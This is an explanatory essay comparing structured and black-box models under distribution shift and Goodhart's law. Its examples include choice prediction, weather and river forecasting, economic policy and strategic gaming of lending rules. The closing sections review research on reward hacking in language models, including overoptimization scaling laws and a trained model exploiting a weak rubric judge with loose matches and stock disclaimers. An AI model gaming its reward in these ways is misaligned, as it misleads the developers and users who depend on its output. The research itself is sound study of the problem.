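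Structured models can also fail on new inputs. Liang describes a model of how people play simple games, in which each player expects the opponent to pick at random and chooses the best reply. The model predicted play very well in existing laboratory games. Fudenberg and Liang then trained an algorithm to find games where the model would probably fail, and when they asked people to play those games, the model predicted play poorly.

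They also looked at existing games where a black-box learning algorithm predicted correctly and the model did not, and noticed that people were playing as if they disliked risk. With risk aversion added, the model matched the algorithm on the existing data and continued to predict well in new games. The algorithm had helped them find an improvement that they could write down as a simple rule and apply to other games.

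### Giving a learner a theory of choice

Researchers can also put a behavioural theory inside a learner. One well-tested candidate is BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a model of how people choose between gambles. As *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) explains, BEAST values each option by adding its estimated expected value, the average of a few imagined outcomes, and random noise. Some imagined outcomes are unbiased draws from the gamble, while others come from biased tools that treat all outcomes as equally likely, reduce each payoff to a gain or a loss, or focus on the worst outcome.

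BEAST can predict that many people will choose a certain $3 over an 80% chance of $4, even though the gamble has a higher expected value ($3.20) and an unbiased draw favours it four times out of five. The certain $3 is more attractive in three other ways: the gamble looks worth only $2 if its two outcomes seem equally likely, its worst outcome is nothing, and it offers a smaller chance of winning anything. BEAST can therefore make this prediction without assuming that people misjudge the probability in the way prospect theory describes.

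According to *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), BEAST reproduces 14 well-documented departures from standard theories of choice and has won two international prediction competitions. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) finds that BEAST predicts risky choices far better than two versions of prospect theory and two other classical models. BEAST had an advantage in this comparison because its training data also included choices made after feedback and choices with unknown probabilities.

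The same paper uses BEAST's numerical prediction as an input to a learning algorithm, BEAST-GB, which is built on gradient-boosted trees. For each pair of gambles, the trees receive BEAST's prediction and a description of the gambles, and learn when people depart from that prediction. When BEAST was the only behavioural input, the algorithm's forecasts of risky choices were about as accurate as the average choice of 17 people who faced the same problem. The paper concludes that with limited data, a better behavioural model leads to better final predictions.

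A later version of the paper reports that BEAST-GB outperformed purely data-driven neural networks on the largest public collection of risky choices and predicted behaviour in experiments unlike those it was trained on. This is encouraging because a learner can follow BEAST where it has little data of its own. But the trees' corrections to BEAST are still subject to the weakness that any forest of trees has outside its training data. Andrews and colleagues left such hybrids to future work, so nobody has compared them with prospect theory on the 44 groups.

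Another approach is to generate training examples from the theory. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) trains a neural network on choices simulated by BEAST and then on human choices, much as TabPFN learns from simulated tables. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* extends this to gambles described in words, using models pretrained on 20,000 numerical gambles labelled by BEAST and then trained on human answers to the verbal ones.

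A network can instead learn only the parts that a theory leaves open. Liang describes a study in which Peterson and colleagues kept prospect theory's equation but let a neural network learn the value of each prize and the weight of each probability. The resulting model predicted new choices better than prospect theory with its usual curves. Liang points out that this flexibility also makes the model less restrictive. A learned value curve gives no guidance about prizes larger than those it was fitted to, whereas the usual curve, z^α, does, although that guidance may be wrong.

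### A language model trained on experiments

Centaur has far more varied training data than the black boxes in the lottery study. Binz and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people.

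Binz and colleagues found that Centaur generally predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than models psychologists had designed for each experiment. They reported that it also predicted people's behaviour well in experiments with a new cover story, with a different number of options, and with a kind of task missing from Psych-101. They proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of how people think.

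Most of the criticism concerns this last claim. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it specifies no mechanism that produces the behaviour. The same system could probably learn any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether reproducing people's choices shows that a model shares their mental processes.

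Centaur may predict well despite these objections, but without a proposed mechanism to examine, we can learn little from its successes about where its predictions will fail. It is also hard to tell how unfamiliar the new experiments were, because Llama was trained on a huge amount of text that probably included descriptions of many similar experiments and their results.

Wu suggests that language models standing in for human subjects be tested in the same way as the models in the lottery study. Researchers would check how well a model's success on known experiments carries over to different ones, using many separate experiments to estimate how often it fails badly. This would allow a fairer comparison with structured models than comparing prospect theory with a forest trained on a single group.

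### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting provides a much larger comparison. Traditional forecasts come from physics-based models, which calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather. *Beyond the record* (2026) explains that people expected the AI models to struggle with record-breaking events because their training data contains no examples of them, whereas the equations of motion still apply when a temperature exceeds the previous record.

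Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three leading AI models with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on single-value forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. They concluded that the physics-based model was better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts this result with a 2024 study by Olivetti and Messori, in which AI models were slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events, most of which break no records.

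The disagreement is partly about how much information a single-number forecast can carry. Suppose tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 42°C and a 90% chance of reaching 36°C, and the local record is 40°C. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, 36.6°C, so it never predicts a record on such days, even when its probabilities are correct. A model that simulates one possible day predicts 42°C a tenth of the time, so over many such days it predicts about the right number of records. But if its simulated temperatures are independent of the actual ones, its mean squared error is 6.5, compared with 3.2 for the first model.

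*Beyond the record* therefore proposes checking whether a forecast gives a reasonable probability to record-breaking weather, even if its average stays within the historical range. Forecasters can produce such probabilities with an ensemble, a set of forecasts representing different ways the weather might develop.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The AI ensembles forecast record heat over land better and missed far fewer records. Their probabilities for extreme heat also matched how often it happened. The ranking depended partly on which estimate of the actual weather the researchers judged the forecasts against. When they used weather station measurements, AI models with extra training on ECMWF's operational data were strongly ahead, including on records.

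*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) returns to single-value forecasts, but converts them into probabilities before scoring them, using the same statistical procedure for each model. This procedure can correct consistent errors, such as always predicting heatwaves two degrees too cool. The scoring gives extra weight to record-breaking values. GraphCast, one of the AI models, beat ECMWF's physics-based model for every weather variable, type of record and forecast length tested.

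This is good evidence that the AI forecasts contain useful information about records, but a raw forecast may still be too low. Correcting it before a heatwave means estimating the correction from earlier events, and few of those will have been as extreme. The evidence on AI ensembles is more directly relevant to deciding whether to issue a warning, and it currently favours the AI models for heat.

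Weather that breaks a local record may also resemble weather elsewhere in an AI model's training data. A temperature of 40°C was unprecedented in London before 2022 but common in other parts of the world. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun et al., 2025) tested how much this matters by training versions of an AI model called FourCastNet without the strongest storms, categories 3 to 5. When these storms were removed everywhere, the model couldn't accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they were removed from only one ocean basin, it had some success with category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

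All the versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

### Rivers without gauges

Hydrologists face a similar problem when they predict the flow of a river that nobody has measured. Process-based models represent how rain and melting snow fill the soil and drain into a river. Their physical principles apply everywhere, but their parameters differ between rivers, and hydrologists normally estimate those parameters from past measurements of flow.

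Kratzert and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, trained a neural network on many rivers at once. Its inputs were daily weather and fixed features, such as soil and vegetation, of each river's catchment (the land that drains into it). They used 531 catchments in the United States and always tested the network on catchments left out of its training data. One of the models they compared it with, the Sacramento model, had the advantage of being fitted separately to 15 years of data from each test river.

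Each model's score was the share of the variation in river flow that it accounted for. The network had a median score of 0.69 on rivers it had not been trained on, compared with 0.64 for the process-based Sacramento model on rivers it had been fitted to. The National Water Model, which the American government runs, had a median of 0.58.

This is the reverse of the lottery result, but the network faced a different kind of new condition. It was trained on hundreds of catchments, so many test catchments probably resembled some in its training data. Its inputs also included catchment features that distinguished kinds of river. A forest trained on lotteries with a single pair of prizes had no comparable advantage. The structured models also differed in how well they fitted the data. Prospect theory fitted people's choices almost as well as the forest did within a group, whereas the Sacramento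 model simplifies how water moves through soil and was less accurate than the network even after fitting.

The river test changed the place but not the climate. If rainfall became heavier than anything in the 531 catchments, the network would have no examples of it to learn from. A process-based model would still account for the water, although parameters fitted to milder storms might be wrong.

### Physics with a learned part

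*Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov et al., 2024) describes NeuralGCM, which keeps the best-understood physics and learns the rest. A solver computes large-scale movements of the atmosphere from physical equations. At each step, a neural network estimates the combined effect of clouds and many other processes that are too small for the model's grid. The researchers trained the network while it was connected to the solver, so they could adjust it according to the accuracy of the whole forecast.

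NeuralGCM forecast the weather about as accurately as the best purely learned models one to ten days ahead, and about as accurately as ECMWF's ensemble one to fifteen days ahead. Given sea-surface temperatures, it also reproduced the climate over several decades. At a resolution of 140 kilometres, its simulations contained tropical cyclones with realistic frequencies and tracks. It needed far less computing than conventional climate models.

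However, Kochkov and colleagues report that it does not extrapolate to climates substantially different from today's. The equations for large-scale motion still hold in a much warmer world, but the network has to estimate the effects of clouds at temperatures and humidities outside its training data. Its errors then feed into the solver at every step. Conventional climate models approximate clouds with simplified formulas. These may also be wrong in a warmer world, but scientists can at least compare them with what they know about clouds.

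## Does structure protect a model from Goodhart's law?

When people use a model to choose among options, they pick those with the highest scores, which tend to include options the model overrates. Other people may also change their behaviour to get a better score. Storms, by contrast, don't form in a particular place because a weather model is weak there. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to proxies of all kinds.

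Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways a proxy can fail under optimisation.

| Variant | Why the proxy stops tracking the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | The top scorer in a test is usually a little less able than the score suggests |
| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme scores | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
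| Causal | The decision-maker's own action breaks the link | A dense group of windmills slows the wind its planners had measured |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the proxy for their own ends | In a story from colonial India, people breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

Wentworth claimed that black-box models are especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law. How far that is true depends on the variant.

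### Noisy scores

Suppose an employer tests job applicants. Their skill follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is skill plus independent normal noise with variance s. The expected skill of an applicant who scores M is then

E[skill | M] = M / (1 + s).

Applicant A scores 2.0 on a long test with s = 1. Applicant B scores 2.5 on a test a quarter as long, with s = 4. A's expected skill is 1.0 and B's is 0.5, so the employer should hire A even though B scored higher.

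Knowing how noisy each score is corrects the choice here, but it doesn't make the scores more precise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant of Goodhart's law unavoidable with any inexact measure. If both applicants had taken the long test, the model would halve both scores without changing their order, so the employer would have more realistic expectations but would hire the same person.

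A black-box learner could learn the same correction from past applicants' scores, test lengths and later performance. The structured model has an advantage when nobody has recorded later performance. If applicants take two versions of the test, each applicant's two scores differ only by noise, and the variance of the difference is 2s. The employer can therefore estimate s without knowing anyone's true skill. But if the employer wrongly assumes that s = 1 for both tests, B's expected skill comes out at 1.25 and B is mistakenly hired, as happens with raw scores.

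### Extreme scores

The extremal variant often comes from a simplification that works well in the ordinary range. Suppose a farmer's profit from x units of fertiliser is 4x − x², and all the data lie between 0 and 1. The best straight line over that range is 3x + 1/6, and its error there is at most 1/6. If the farmer can apply up to 4 units, the line's highest prediction is 12.2, at x = 4, where the real profit is zero.

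A farmer who fits a quadratic instead will apply 2 units and earn 4. A random forest predicts a profit of a little under 3 for every amount above 1, so a farmer who uses it has no reason to go far beyond 1 unit, where the profit is about 3. The farmer therefore earns more with the right structure than with the forest, but less with the wrong structure.

The process itself may also change. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the relationship between wind speed and height, which is different above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Measurements taken within that layer can't show the change, but someone who knows how the atmosphere works can anticipate it.

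Very high scores can mislead even when the relationship never changes, if the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous. Suppose the noise in the employer's test follows a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has much heavier tails. At the standard scale, about 0.6% of errors are above 100 or below −100.

| Score | Expected skill, normal noise (s = 1) | Expected skill, Cauchy noise |
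|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

For example, if an applicant of skill 1 and an applicant of skill 0 both score 100, their errors are 99 and 100. Under the Cauchy distribution, an error of 99 is only 1.02 times as likely as an error of 100, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence for skill 1 over skill 0. Under the normal distribution, an error of 99 is e^99.5 times as likely as an error of 100.

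The result is more general than this example. If the errors are independent of the goal and have heavy tails, while the goal has light tails, then the expected value of the goal eventually returns to its average without selection as selection on the proxy gets stronger. If the goal's tails are as heavy as those of the errors, strong selection can still raise its expected value, because many of the highest proxy scores will reflect high values of the goal.

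An employer who knows the shape of the noise will prefer an applicant who scores 2.5 to one who scores 100, while an employer who assumes the noise is normal will hire the applicant who scores 100 and expect extraordinary ability. Knowing the shape of the noise avoids this bad choice, but no score raises expected skill much above 0.75.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something people value. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the proxy covers only some of the valued features. They proved that if optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, reducing it would free resources to raise the proxy further.

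In Neth's example, the features are happiness x and beauty y, and true value is x + y. Resources limit the choices to those where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, with neither feature below zero. The best choice is about 3.32 of each, for a true value of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25.

Suppose someone starts with 2 units each of happiness (x) and beauty (y), and cares only about happiness. They can raise x to 4 without changing y, which increases the total from 4 to 6. Any further increase in x requires reducing y. Raising x by the last 0.25 reduces y to zero, and the total falls to 4.25. That is still slightly better than the starting total, but someone who began with 3 of each would see their total fall from 6 to 4.25.

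Neth shows that optimising a proxy must eventually make things worse than they were at the start if two conditions hold for some feature the proxy omits: the feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. He considers these conditions plausible for many things people value. The theorem is about the end of the process and does not establish how soon the harm begins.

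One remedy Neth discusses is to keep changing the proxy as different features become important, but this requires measuring all the features and their effects on true value. Another is to stop when things get worse, which requires only a rough sense of the direction of change. A structured model can help with the second remedy if it represents the shared resources, but naming the features in the proxy doesn't help with features the proxy leaves out. In the example, someone who knows the limit can see that raising x above 4 means reducing y, even if nobody can measure beauty directly.

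### Inflation and unemployment

In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, the decision-maker's intervention breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who raises pupils' marks by altering them, which adds nothing to the pupils' knowledge. In a causal graph where knowledge affects marks, changing the marks has no effect on knowledge. A flexible learner trained on unaltered marks would wrongly predict greater knowledge from the raised marks, however accurate it had been before.

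The best-known case from economics is the Phillips curve. A. W. Phillips found in almost a century of data that unemployment was usually low when inflation was high. A government might conclude that it can keep unemployment low by keeping inflation high. Robert Lucas complained in his 1976 critique that this idea had gone "from obvious fallacy to cornerstone of the theory of economic policy".

A simple model shows the mistake. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that people expect, both in per cent, and let unemployment be

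u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ).

When prices rise faster than people expected, firms hire more workers. Suppose that for many years inflation varied randomly around 2% and people always expected 2%. The data then lie exactly on the line u = 6 − 0.5π, which seems to imply that unemployment will stay at 3% for as long as inflation stays at 6%.

Now the central bank raises inflation to 6%, and people begin to expect whatever inflation was the year before.

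| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | 4% | 6% | 6% |

The gain lasts one year. To keep unemployment at 3%, the bank would have to raise inflation by another four points every year, to 10%, 14% and so on. When it starts to bring inflation down in year 3, inflation and unemployment are both higher than they were at the beginning.

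Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted this kind of breakdown. *Gears vs Behavior* recounts that each published a simple model in which the Phillips curve depended on individuals' expectations and would fail once people expected steady inflation. In the 1970s central banks pursued more inflation, people came to expect it, and for several years both inflation and unemployment were high (stagflation).

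This is good evidence for structured models, because the prediction came before the event and contradicted the existing data. But Friedman and Phelps succeeded because they included expectations, and a structured model that left expectations out would have failed too. A black-box learner with data from countries that had already lived with high inflation might also have learned that the gain was temporary.

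Economists responded by building models with microfoundations, which derive the behaviour of the whole economy from the choices of individual people and firms. These models still depend on assumptions about how people form expectations. In the example, suppose the bank cuts inflation from 6% to 2% in a single year. Unemployment rises to 7% if people expect last year's inflation to continue, but stays at 5% if they believe the bank's announcement immediately. In the early 1980s, American unemployment rose above 10% while the Federal Reserve brought inflation down, so an unemployment forecast that assumed immediate belief would have been much too low.

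Microfounded models also gave little warning of the 2008 financial crisis. Most of the ones central banks used at the time did not represent banks in detail. The way people form expectations may also change under a new policy, so Lucas's critique can apply to microfounded models too.

### Gaming and improvement

Computer scientists study one form of the adversarial variant under the name strategic classification. A decision-maker adopts a rule f, and a person with features x changes them by an amount a to maximise

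f(x + a) − c(a; x),

where c is the cost of the change. Early work treated all such changes as gaming. But if a bank rewards applicants for paying their bills on time, some may become more reliable borrowers.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines improvement as a rise in the average true outcome caused by people's response to a scoring rule. The response is gaming if it raises their scores but not the outcome. Suppose a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule rewards improvement. If good engineers simply tend to contribute more, applicants can raise their scores by contributing without getting better at the job.

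Using only features that cause the outcome may seem a safe way to avoid gaming, but it isn't necessary. In an example based on one of theirs, practice raises skill and skill raises a test score, and the company looks only at the score. An applicant can add a units of practice and raise the score by b units in total, at a cost of

½(a² − ab + 1.25b²).

The term −ab means that practising makes it easier to raise the score. The applicant does best with a = 0.5 and b = 1, so skill rises by 0.5, even though the score has no effect on skill. Without that term, the applicant would do no extra practice and would raise the score by 0.8 through tricks.

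Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reward improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes. Anyone with a procedure that reliably finds such rules could use it repeatedly to work out the causal graph. This shows that designers need causal knowledge, but not that they need structured models. As with the sprinkler network, records of past applicants may fit causal graphs with different arrow directions equally well. The company could find out more by paying a random group of programmers to contribute and then testing their skill.

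*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) also studies settings where people's responses can change the outcome, but describes the literature as still far from applicable in real social settings. A decision-maker who only wants to predict accurately despite gaming has an easier task. They need to know how people will change their inputs, which they can measure by experiment.

### Paying people to fool an app

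In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) did this in Kenya, where many lenders use phone records to decide how much to lend. They gave 1,557 people a smartphone app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use. The law didn't allow the researchers to make real loans, so they paid weekly rewards through the app instead.

In some weeks, people received the same reward however they used their phones, which showed their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid them for one randomly chosen action, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate the cost of changing each behaviour. In their model, someone who normally makes x₀ calls and earns β for each one chooses a number x to maximise

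βx − ½c(x − x₀)²,

which gives x = x₀ + β/c. The estimated cost c was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. For a typical person, half a US cent per action would therefore produce about 14 extra texts but only one extra call.

If everyone sent 14 extra texts, the researchers could simply subtract 14. The problem is that some people change their behaviour much more easily than others. People at the 90th percentile of this ability found it about twice as easy as people at the 10th, so extra texts add noise to the prediction. The researchers allowed for this by choosing the weights β and a constant α to minimise

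E[(y − α − β(x₀ + β/c))²],

where y is the true characteristic that the rule is meant to predict, and c varies between people. An input that people can easily change then usually gets less weight. They called the result a strategy-robust rule.

LASSO is a standard form of linear regression that shrinks weights and drops weak inputs. Its rule for income gave each text sent a weight of −0.395 cents. The strategy-robust rule reduced this to −0.107 cents and dropped incoming texts, but it gave calls nearly the same weight as LASSO did.

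In the final weeks, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. Some people saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how their behaviour would affect the payment. The table shows the typical difference between the payment people received and the payment they should have received given their real characteristics, averaged over all the characteristics.

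| Rule | Error with the formula hidden | Error with the formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

When the formula was shown, the strategy-robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance. Compared with the standard rule's error when its formula was hidden, error with the formula shown was 23% higher for the standard rule and 9.3% higher for the strategy-robust rule.

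This is direct evidence that a model of people's responses can reduce gaming. But phone use predicted people's characteristics poorly, accounting for only about 3% of the variation in income. Each rule was also linear, with at most three inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how a neural network or random forest would have done. The behavioural model ranked the rules better than it predicted their errors. For the standard rule with the formula shown, it predicted an error of $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction of $4.02 for the strategy-robust rule was close.

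### Is a readable rule easier to game?

A common objection to interpretable models is that people can exploit a rule more easily when they understand it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, make this point about laws that give people a right to an explanation. Their experiment supports it. When the formula was hidden, about 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against the direction it rewarded. When people could see the formula, about 75% went in the rewarded direction.

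One reply is that secrecy often fails. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a man who used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out an African lender's secret rule, then took $30,000 in one day. A lender that relies on secrecy may not discover the problem until it has lost money.

Who can read the model also matters. A bank can keep a three-line formula secret from applicants while its own staff check it for weaknesses. Applicants can also probe a neural network, even if nobody understands it. Some rules are even worth publishing. If an exam rewards knowledge that pupils can acquire only by studying, telling them what it covers will encourage them to study.

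These replies weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. In Kenya, the hidden standard rule still had a smaller error than the published strategy-robust one. An organisation that could keep its rule secret indefinitely, and owed nobody an explanation, would predict more accurately by keeping it secret. For organisations that can't or shouldn't do this, modelling people's responses reduces the accuracy lost by publishing the rule.

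### Exploiting a wrong structure

Structure helps most with the causal and adversarial variants, because data from before a new policy or published rule can't show how people will respond to it. With noisy or extreme scores, structure helps when someone knows how the errors behave or where the usual relationship stops holding. But an optimiser can exploit a false assumption in a structured model as it can any other faulty proxy, as in the example of the farmer and the straight line.

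A simulation by Björkegren and colleagues shows how much errors in the assumed costs of changing behaviour can matter. Ordinary regression had an average squared error of 3,961 once people responded to it. The strategy-robust rule had an error of 1.9 when the researchers gave it the correct costs. When they doubled those costs and ignored how changing one behaviour affects the cost of changing another, the error rose to 10.8, still far below that of ordinary regression. However, the researchers chose the example to show how badly standard methods can fail.

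Retraining the ordinary regression on all the data so far, including people's responses, reduced its error to 626 after one round and 8.4 after two. In this example, two rounds were enough to do slightly better than the structured model with wrong costs. Getting close to the best rule took about a thousand rounds, each with a new rule for people to respond to. Retraining on only the latest data never converged.

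Rough estimates of how costly behaviours are to change may sometimes be enough. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, also used costs from a survey that asked people to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The guesses implied that calls were about 1.4 times as costly to change as texts, while the experiment had found a ratio of about 14. According to the behavioural model, a rule based on the guesses would still achieve about four fifths of the possible improvement for income, but for intelligence it would do no better than the standard rule.

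The most serious errors may come from a step that nobody thought to model. For example, an economist might use television ownership to estimate a family's wealth, since richer families buy more televisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Banerjee and others in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey. A model that correctly links wealth to televisions will still underestimate these families' wealth if it assumes they report ownership honestly.

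## Do structured reward models resist reward hacking better?

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers of language models usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Reward hacking happens when the language model raises its score in ways that don't improve its answers, or that make them worse. Researchers have tried to prevent this by giving the reward more structure, such as separate scores for accuracy and clarity. In experiments so far, structure has often reduced reward hacking but hasn't stopped it.

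### A single score

A standard reward model is a large network that reads a prompt and an answer and produces one number, r. To train it, developers collect comparisons in which people say which of two answers they prefer. The Bradley–Terry formula, which has the same form as the earlier model of choices between hot and cold drinks, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

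Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula is a simple theory of how people choose, but the network that computes r is a black-box learner.

Developers can then optimise the score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 for the best of four answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

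Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation increases. Human judgements are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score was close to

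d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, it peaks at a divergence of 6.25, or about the best of 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping early. Normally distributed noise in the proxy would slow the gold score's rise, as in the example of the job applicants, but couldn't make it fall.

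Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the answers. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much additional data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 300,000 comparisons to about 1.2 billion would improve the score as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm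 fitted almost as well, and would require 150 million comparisons instead of 1.2 billion. On either curve, collecting more comparisons is a slow way to make a reward model safer to optimise. The experiment used no human judges and no reinforcement learning.

Many papers on reward models instead report scores on a static benchmark such as RewardBench. The score is the share of pairs of finished answers in which the model rates the better answer higher. A high score is only weak evidence that a model resists hacking. If a model wildly overrates one answer in a thousand, its score will hardly change, but a search through 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of including at least one such answer.

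### Separate scores for named qualities

A structured reward model can score several qualities separately and combine the scores using weights that people can read. If an answer gets 8 for correctness and 3 for clarity, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its reward is 6.5, and people can see that 5.6 of that comes from correctness. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, which scores 19 such objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Another network sets the weights, so people can see what the weights are but not why they have those values. ArmoRM did well on RewardBench.

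Length is an obvious feature to separate, since *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies writing style, especially length, as the most common target of reward hacking. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one intended to capture length and the other quality, and drops the length output before reinforcement learning.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several of these designs under optimisation in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. All the reward models were built on a 2-billion-parameter language model. The researchers used them to train a language model of the same size on 20,000 prompts, and separately to choose the best of up to 405 answers. The prompts came from a different source than the reward models' training data, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model judged the results.

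With the ODIN design, the gold score rose modestly under best-of-n but fell during reinforcement learning. Averaging an ordinary reward model with a separately trained model of named qualities worked well in reinforcement learning, but under best-of-n it did worse than the ordinary model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the named scores, which are less accurate because detailed ratings are scarce. Their own design did best in both tests. It trains a single Bradley–Terry score and the named scores together on the same internal features.

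After training, they could use only the single score with about the same result. So the benefit seems to come from what the network learned while predicting the named qualities, not from having a readable reward during optimisation. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high single score guarantees a minimum average for the named scores. But the theorem is about the model's scores, which may be wrong.

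### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of things that a good answer to a particular prompt should do. During training, another language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each item, and the reward is

Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k,

where w_k is the weight of item k, and s_k is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer that meets items weighted 5 and 3 but misses one weighted 2 gets 0.8. Everything except the judge is readable.

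Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies, not used in training, then checked the results against the same rubrics.

On answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the three checkers on 83% of medical rubric items and wrongly passed 10%. Training made its errors far more common. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the items that the judge had newly started to pass. On medical questions, the share of these that all three checkers rejected, measured by weight, rose from 39% at first to 65% by the end. On science questions it rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 28% and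 didn't rise. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge to a similar extent.

In most of the errors, the answer met an item only loosely. In about a third, the item required two things and the answer supplied only one, such as a drug's name without the dose. In about a fifth, the answer merely covered the right topic. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that a judge may even keep giving credit for an item after someone deletes the passage that earned it.

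A perfect judge would not solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three checkers to compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. Given the rubric, the checkers preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

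The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% was on errors or other things it should avoid. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a rubric item that rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider. A model can satisfy this item by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer, without any reasoning about safety.

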